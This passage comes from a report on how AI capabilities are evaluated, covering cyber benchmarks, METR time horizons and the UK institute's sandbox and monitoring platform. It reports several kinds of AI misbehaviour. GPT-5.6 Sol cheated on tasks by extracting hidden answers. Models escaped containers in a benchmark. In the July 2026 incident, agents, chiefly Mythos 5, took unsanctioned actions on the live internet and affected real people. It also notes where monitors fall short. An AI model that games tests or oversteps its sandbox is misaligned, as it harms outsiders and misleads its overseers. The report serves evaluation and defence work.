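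The models ranked in the same order on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models reached the benchmark's highest level on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests, which they attribute, without further explanation, to the "specifics" of Kimi K3's hosting. Timing may have been the problem, because they published the results on 23 July and Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. Until the release, the institutes couldn't download the model and run it on their own servers, as CAISI had done with earlier Chinese models. The UK institute said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open models once the weights were public.

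As a result, Kimi K3's overall cyber score, which CAISI calculates with item response theory, is based on ExploitBench alone. The other models' scores are based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes therefore give Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval, but even this probably understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for the small number of tasks but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the one skill ExploitBench tests. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each beat the other on one of CAISI's two cyber benchmarks, so a model's rank can depend on which skill is tested. The results from The Last Ones are reassuring because it is a different kind of test and ranks the models in the same order.

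### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, had given the model 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24.4%. Neither report explains the difference, which corresponds to about 20 of the benchmark's 656 flags. The 21.4% score had a standard error of 0.9 points. If the other score was equally precise, a difference of 3 points would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

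A change in settings is more likely. CAISI had limited each agent to 300 messages per task and used its own port, with the AutoNudge feature switched on. The joint report gives no such details for ExploitBench, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit, the software or something else changed. The choice of score matters for close comparisons. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points with GLM-5.2's newer score and by 11 with its older one. The newer score is better here because it comes from the same report as Kimi K3's.

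### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK institute's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind comes from both kinds of test. On the puzzles, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

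The institute gives the ranges less weight because it has so few of them. Its puzzle results don't depend much on the token budget, since the open models matched the same closed models when the institute raised the limit to 50 million tokens.

In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cares about the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

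Kimi K3's results suggest that the gap depends on whether it is measured by average steps or by completing the range. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the average of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range, was released only about three months before Kimi K3. The five-month estimate is more believable, because Kimi K3 completed the range in only one of ten attempts.

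The gap may have narrowed again since the July estimate. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai compared. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Developers' figures for their own models deserve some caution, and DeepSeek's estimate of its lag had been much shorter than CAISI's.

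### Networks without defenders

The institute names three ways in which The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network. The simulated network has no defenders or defensive software. The agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a path to the goal, whereas an attacker on a real network can't be sure that one exists.

These simplifications make success easier, but the token limit and the simple scaffold make it harder, so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a model could do to a real company. The institute concludes from the complete attacks only that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. This is still a serious finding, because such networks exist. A model that can't get past step 11 without opposition is unlikely to do better against defenders, unless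 it has a higher token limit or better tools.

Every model faces the same conditions, so evaluators can also use the range to measure progress between generations, at least until the best models finish it nearly every time. The institute said in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. It plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. Independent researchers also want tests with active defenders, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for them.

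AISI has begun some of this work. In a July exercise, it had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform that had the same detection systems. Every model found something worth fixing. The exercise was meant to improve the platform's security, so it doesn't provide a score that can replace the one from The Last Ones.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, offers an open collection of ranges, some with defences on the machines under attack. Unlike the institute's private ranges, these are open to outside inspection for faults, but they are also more exposed to contamination.

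Harder ranges may not stay useful for long either, as Zero Energy showed. Adding human defenders will make ranges more realistic but tests harder to repeat, since people get tired and learn from earlier attacks. Automated defenders would behave more consistently and could face hundreds of attempts. More realistic tests also need better isolation. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organisations.

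## Scaling up task-length measurement: METR's time horizons

The UK institute rates its hacking puzzles by how long an expert needs to solve them. METR applies the same idea to software work in general and summarizes a model's results as a single length of time. This 50% time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. When a benchmark saturates, scores on its replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that human time puts very different tests on one scale, so a single chart can show both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and models that write complex programs.

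### Timing people and fitting a curve

The first version had 170 tasks from three collections. One consists of 66 single steps from a programmer's work, which take a person one to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, contains tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times most tasks by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and asking them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the remaining tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

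The probability *p* that a model completes a task of length *t* is then

*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses. The formula closely resembles item response theory. Ability is the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the human time, but the difficulty comes from timing people and not from the models' own results.

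Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 over four doublings of task length, so they halve with each doubling (β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69). Two doublings from 30 minutes bring the odds to 1 to 1, so the 50% time horizon is two hours. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With more than two task lengths, the curve usually can't pass through every point, so a computer finds the *h* and β that best fit the successes and failures.

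The same curve puts the agent's 99% horizon at about 1.2 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always solved around a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

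### Running a thousand attempts

METR runs its evaluations in the cloud on a platform it built on Inspect. Before the main test, its staff try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. For an open-weight model, they also have to find a reliable hosting company that won't keep data, because some of the tasks are private.

METR staff then start six independent runs of each task, roughly 1,000 runs in total. These should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or a task needs repair, so some runs have to start again. Language models and keyword searches flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so METR skips some models. By September 2026, for example, it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus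 4.7.

### From 170 tasks to 228

In January 2026, METR released a revised version called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scorers had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of these 31, one fewer than in the old suite, and relied on estimates for the others.

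METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the original version. Some of the others were no longer available or would have needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table shows seven of the new estimates, in minutes:

| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
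| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend since 2023 became steeper, and its doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a 26% higher growth rate. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had not rerun the oldest models.

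The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The interval is still wide, from under three hours to over 12.

METR also replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it had developed in 2023, with Inspect. The announcement offers little explanation beyond Inspect being open source and widely adopted. To find out whether the change affected scores, METR ran some models on both systems (horizons again in minutes):

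| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the differences almost disappeared. METR concludes that changes to the suite and random variation between runs explain most of the change in the estimates, and the software had a relatively small effect. o3's results support this. Its horizon rose by 22 minutes when METR switched to the new tasks on Vivaria, and by only three more when it moved those tasks to Inspect.

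### Too few long tasks

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of the suite. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, so one success or failure can change the estimate a lot. If an agent succeeds on 90% of four-hour tasks and on three of five 16-hour tasks, a curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of 22 hours. Solving one more of the five flattens the curve and raises the horizon to about 170 hours. METR's real estimates are steadier because the curve also fits the other tasks, but since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

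Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that long tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Timing three people on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, as much as timing three people on each of 40 one-hour tasks. METR uses only successful attempts, so it needs even more hours if someone gives up. Estimating task times is cheaper, but if the estimates for all the long tasks are twice the true times, the measured horizons of the strongest models will be up to twice their true length.

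The choice of statistical method matters more as models solve more of the suite's tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older models. The January figures above predate this correction.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can have a much larger effect. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same type of scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

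| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, and the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

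METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is the most sensible default, since the horizon should reflect tasks the model solved as intended, but it underestimates the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

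OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The November update

METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks much longer than those in the old suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) gives a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

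METR evidently still finds horizons useful but no longer relies on them alone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers reportedly judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model with a week-long horizon on tasks that a program can check can therefore still be unable to design a good evaluation.

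### What critics object to and how METR replies

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the method almost guarantees a steady trend. METR mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier, and under the logistic formula, a new model that solves just one more task tends to continue the line. In response to questions about the trend, METR says that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it sees no sign of the slowdown that would justify a curve with a ceiling. This is a good defence of the trend's shape, but recent points still depend on a small number of tasks.

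Other critics doubt that the horizons apply to real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside AI companies. After an adjustment in the models' favour, he finds that models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's chart give a length 33 times the OpenAI figure.

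OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded in 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Extrapolating this far from two points is crude, but the result agrees with Naam's. A 40-hour working week is about 18 times the 50% horizon.

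METR accepts much of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It also says its human times resemble those of a new employee or freelancer, not of somebody who already knows the project. Naam notes estimates that experts in the field could be up to ten times faster, which might explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. Time horizons are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how much of a researcher's week an agent can take over.

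### Measuring research speed from company data

Evaluators who measure time horizons to learn whether AI is speeding up its own development can try to measure that speedup directly. METR did so at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It received data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

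The most concrete evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published a factor of 1.7, but METR's calculation included newer models that the company had not released.

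Like time horizons, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

The cause of the speed-up was harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

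Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that most of the evidence METR found most informative is redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it model access and tokens (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

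METR could update the index calculation with little effort if Anthropic kept supplying scores. The rest of the assessment would be difficult to scale up. At 11 weeks per company, one team would need more than a year to assess five developers in turn. Each developer would also have to agree, and might redact different evidence. Anyone can compare growth rates using public scores, but those scores leave out unreleased models.

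### Grading by hand at Epoch AI

Epoch AI instead gave models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which they graded with a rubric based on the standards for human employees. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the October round tested six models on 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

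Epoch reran the test in November, and again none of the six models met the employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of automatic benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Replacing the human graders with the same models would therefore risk inflating the scores.

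The sample is small. If the November round again used 11 tasks and a model's marks typically vary by 20 points from task to task, each average has a standard error of about 6 points. Without pairing the marks by task, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so a gap of 17 points is only just statistically significant.

Epoch has shown that it can repeat such a test within weeks. If six models each attempt 11 tasks once, a few people can grade the resulting 66 pieces of work. Six attempts per task, as in METR's horizon tests, would produce 396, and every new model would add more. Other organisations could test models on their own work in the same way, but a score of 65% at one of them would not mean the same as 65% at Epoch, because each would apply its own standard.

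## Computing, isolation and cost: the UK institute's evaluation platform

Epoch AI's staff can grade 66 pieces of work by hand, but METR's thousand attempts per model mostly need automated grading, as do the UK institute's cyber tests, in which a single attempt can use 100 million tokens. On 18 June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems it had spent two years building for such tests. The institute argues that most of this work goes undocumented, so every team that attempts serious evaluation starts from scratch.

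The Playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale. Organisations can copy the whole platform or adopt individual parts.

### The evaluation framework

The first layer is Inspect, in which a test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver is the code that works through each item in the dataset, either by asking the model one question or by running an agent in a loop. None of these parts depends on which company made the model, so an evaluator can usually repeat a test on a new model by changing only the model name.

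The connections to developers still need maintenance. AISI's *Software Engineer*, a job advert for its platform teams, mentions debugging Inspect during a testing exercise because a developer has changed its software.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, used to have its own evaluation framework. After trying Inspect for three months, it retired that framework and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. Apollo said it switched because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", namely secure sandboxes for agents and tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

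The institute is quoting a satisfied user, but the reasoning is sound for a small organisation. Sandboxes need constant security work, and Apollo gains little from having its own, but using the institute's means depending on code it doesn't control. The institute has also helped CAISI and METR adopt its sandbox software, so a security flaw there could expose four evaluators at once. A faulty port can spread through the benchmark library in a similar way.

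### Isolation matched to the risk of a test

An agent with a command line can delete files or attack the machine it runs on, by accident or because the test requires it. As a basic protection, Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, so the agent has no direct access to the process that runs the test and keeps the log.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes:

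- Tooling: which tools the model gets, and whether it can run code at all.
- Host: how well the sandbox protects the machine underneath.
- Network: which outside systems the agent can reach, including the internet.

The toolkit has three plugins. Docker Compose runs one or more containers, which are separate from each other but share the host's operating system kernel. Kubernetes handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and the institute recommends it for high-risk tests.

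The institute leaves the choice to the technical lead and the senior person responsible for each test. Reasonable choices might look like this:

| Test | Tools | Host isolation | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice chemistry | None | None needed | None |
| Fixing a bug in a Python project | Shell, file editor | Container | None |
| Attacking a simulated company | Shell, hacking tools | Virtual machines | Simulated network only |
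| Breaking out of a container | Shell | Container inside a virtual machine | None |

Containers alone would be too weak for the last two tests. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes a benchmark of 18 escape scenarios, which run inside a hardened virtual machine to hold any agent that gets out of its container. In March 2026 the institute reported that leading models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes. No model solved the hardest scenarios, which would take an experienced professional one to two hours, but models have become much better at hacking since then. One model found a way out that the designers had not planned, so evaluators can't assume their own containers are free of configuration mistakes.

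The network setting is easy to get wrong. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this part of Inspect, explains that a Docker sandbox has no network access if Inspect generates the configuration. If evaluators supply their own, the sandbox can connect to the internet unless they include the line that disables networking, because Docker Compose allows outgoing connections by default. That line restricts only what runs inside the container, so a web-search tool, which runs outside it, still works.

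### The gateway to model providers

A gateway is a central service that passes requests from the evaluation software to developers' models. It checks who sent each request and adds the developer's secret key before forwarding it. Without a gateway, researchers need a key from every developer whose models they test, and anyone who gets hold of a key can spend the organisation's money. The gateway can also record each call and refuse further ones when a project has used up its budget. The institute's stated aims for the gateway are to audit use and control costs without slowing down research.

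METR's platform uses a similar arrangement, which METR describes in *sandbox network isolation*. The process running the evaluation identifies itself with a short-lived token and never handles a developer's key. The keys also stay out of the agent's environment, so an agent can't use one to call models outside the test.

A gateway lets the organisation cut off access to a model from one place, which is useful in an emergency. It is also a single point of failure, and it can introduce errors, like the reasoning setting that got lost on the way to a host in Epoch AI's tests.

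### The researchers' platform

Researchers also need a machine to work on, access to data, computing power, and a way to turn finished work into an application that others can use. The institute provides these on a platform built on Amazon's cloud. Because researchers share the platform, it has to keep each researcher's data and running jobs separate from everyone else's.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports a flaw in that separation. In an exercise on a copy of the platform, a model with an ordinary researcher's access reached other users' data and workloads, using five linked steps and less than £150 worth of tokens. The engineers have since fixed the flaw, which they thought a routine review would probably have missed.

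The exercise also tested the platform's alarms. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one identified some of the aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic. The institute published these findings on 7 July 2026, three weeks before a real incident in which it needed those alarms.

### Hosting the largest open models

The last layer is for open-weight models that are too big for ordinary servers. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, which leaves only 128 gigabytes for the conversations of all the agents using the model at once. At 16 bits, the model needs 2,000 gigabytes, so it must be split across two servers.

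Hosting software splits the model across the chips and processes requests from many agents together. While one agent waits for a command to finish in the sandbox, others can use the chips. This saves money because a rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle.

The institute describes this layer as supercomputer-scale but doesn't name a machine or give GPU hours in its announcement. The natural candidate is Isambard-AI, Britain's AI supercomputer in Bristol. University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* lists vLLM, a popular program for hosting models, among the tools available there, and the institute's job advert lists vLLM experience as an advantage.

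Supercomputers are not ideal for agent tests. Isambard-AI uses Slurm, a system that gives jobs a share of the machine for a limited time. This works well for training a model, but in an agent test the model has to stay available for hours while sandboxes elsewhere call it. If the job's time runs out, every unfinished attempt loses access to the model. Isambard-AI also has Kubernetes, which is better suited to services that run continuously.

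### One hacking task through all five layers

Suppose a researcher wants to run a capture-the-flag task many times on a large open-weight model. The agent works in one container, and the flag is in a second container, which is the target of the attack.

The researcher starts the run from a machine on the platform. Inspect loads the task and starts a fresh pair of containers for each attempt, so agents can't interfere with one another. It builds the containers from stored images. Unless the evaluator has specified an exact version, these images can change unnoticed when their publishers update them.

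Inspect then copies the flag into the victim container and sends the task description to the model through the gateway, which can record the call and charge it to the project. A commercial developer would charge by the token, while a model on the institute's own hardware uses the institute's computing time.

The model replies with a command, and Inspect runs it in the agent's container. If the command prints more than 10 megabytes, the built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report no error, so the agent could miss a flag near the beginning. Inspect may retry a command that times out, up to twice by default. Retrying helps when the container service is unreliable, but it can spoil a task if the first try has already changed something.

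Inspect handles errors differently depending on their cause. If the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist, the model receives the error message and can try something else. If the connection to a remote container breaks, the model gets no message, and Inspect marks the attempt as an error.

At the end, the scorer checks the flag and Inspect deletes the containers. Inspect's log contains the conversation and the score, and a separate trace records when each command began and ended, so commands that hung are easy to find. Inspect writes each attempt to the log when it finishes, so if a hundred attempts run side by side and the machine crashes, the researcher may recover very few of them.

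### Machines, tokens and staff

The time a large evaluation takes depends on how many sandboxes can run at once. By default, Inspect allows two Docker sandboxes per processor, so a machine with 16 processors runs 32. If METR's thousand attempts took two hours each, this machine would need about 63 hours. To finish within a day, it would need to run at least 84 sandboxes at once.

Raising the limit on the same machine can push containers close to their resource limits. AISI warns that this can make evaluations unstable or cause them to fail. It may also change scores, as Anthropic found in its experiment with hardware limits.

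Tokens are a large expense only when many attempts are run. At the price given earlier, $85 for 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, 122 full-length attempts at a simulated network would cost about $10,400. That is roughly a month's pay for a mid-range platform engineer at the institute, where salaries for the role run from £65,000 to £145,000 a year including allowances.

The tokens for the security exercise cost less than £1,000 in total. Having a model review the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to separate the serious findings from many false alarms.

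An evaluator can also save money by stopping tests early. In 2026 the institute released optstop, a tool that it says continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Suppose an evaluator uses a cruder rule on a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, and stops a task after four attempts if the agent has always succeeded or always failed. If this happens on half the tasks, the total drops from 1,000 attempts to 700. But an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will succeed four times in a row 41% of the time, and the evaluator would then record its success rate as 100%.

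### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces them to a routine exercise that compared a new simulated network with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs in total, with open internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which affected real people. The most serious was an attempt to tamper with a public open-source project, which a human maintainer rejected. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was careful.

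Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The usual 95% interval for ten runs out of 122 is about 5% to 14%, but it assumes that the runs are independent. These runs were not, because each had its own sandbox but all shared the same internet, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online.

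In the toolkit's terms, host isolation held and the network was open. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because models with alignment training had not clearly needed that instruction before. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts five possible contributing factors in the institute's technical report.

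One cause was an error in the prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Test faults normally only lower a score, as in the joint exercise, but this one may have pushed agents towards actions outside the test. Some agents also overstepped when their instructions were correct. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

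Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but detecting the unsanctioned activity, which had begun on 25 July, took much longer. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation itself had no live monitoring.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, introduced the report with "It happened again." According to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a system using OpenAI's models in a cyber evaluation had got into Hugging Face's production systems earlier that summer. By Taylor's account, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

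### What the institute changed

The institute stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. In August it set out changes to internet access, monitoring and test design.

Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. The institute is also building controls that restrict which connections an agent in a simulated network can make. It already used such controls in all its evaluations except the tests of hacking ability.

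The new monitoring is supposed to flag or block actions outside the test while an agent is still running. If a second language model monitors the agent, the cost depends on how much it reads. The agent in the earlier example of CAISI's token budget processed about 20 million tokens, most of them repeatedly, in a conversation that grew to 500,000 tokens. A monitor that reads each new message once adds only about 2.5% to that total, but it may miss a plan that unfolds over many harmless-looking steps. Rereading the whole conversation at every step roughly doubles the total.

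The institute now wants evaluators to design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could do if that happens. It is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way, which should make the scores more reliable and improve security.

On 1 October the institute published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. In its August report, the institute had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. That audit is important because open internet access and disabled filters had been common in the field. METR was to conduct an independent review, but in August the two organisations were still discussing its scope. On 23 October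 AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

### Realistic conditions or tight containment

Real attackers have internet access and will look for ways around a model's filters, so a test that blocks the internet and leaves the filters on may underestimate the danger. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) presents a similar argument from the institute for simulated networks: simple hacking puzzles are too unrealistic to show what advanced models can do. Closed sandboxes also cause false failures, as the blocked download did in the joint exercise.

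An agent in a closed environment may also realise that it is being tested, which could change its behaviour. In an experiment the institute described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox on its research platform identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the research timeline, despite some countermeasures. With the internet switched off, the institute might also have missed the kind of behaviour it saw in the July incident, which it had never seen so clearly before.

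The main argument for containment is that open access puts outsiders at risk for the sake of a better measurement, and they never agreed to take part. The risk grows with every generation of models. The institute had considered open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. Open access can also make the measurement worse, because agents can look up answers and, as in July, influence each other's runs.

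Much of the realism doesn't require the live internet. If agents need it mainly to download tools, the evaluator can provide a local copy of the software. Another option is a list of permitted sites, and METR's platform requires evaluators to name each one exactly. But a list is not enough by itself, because programmers get much of their software from GitHub, where some of the July actions also took place. An evaluator would have to allow downloads from such a site and block everything an agent tries to post there.

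Simulations can cover some of the rest. In September the institute used simulated environments, which put no outsiders at risk, to test how often models carry out the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted. It found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

The closed set-up seems clearly better for measuring what a model can do. It may lower some scores, but evaluators can report that limitation, whereas they can't undo harm to a stranger. Live access is easier to defend for testing how a model behaves on the real internet, if someone is watching and can stop the run.

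## Reading transcripts to find false scores

Evaluators search transcripts to check scores, because an average can be wrong even if the test ran without an obvious fault. They also search them for unsafe behaviour, as in the audit that the UK institute promised.

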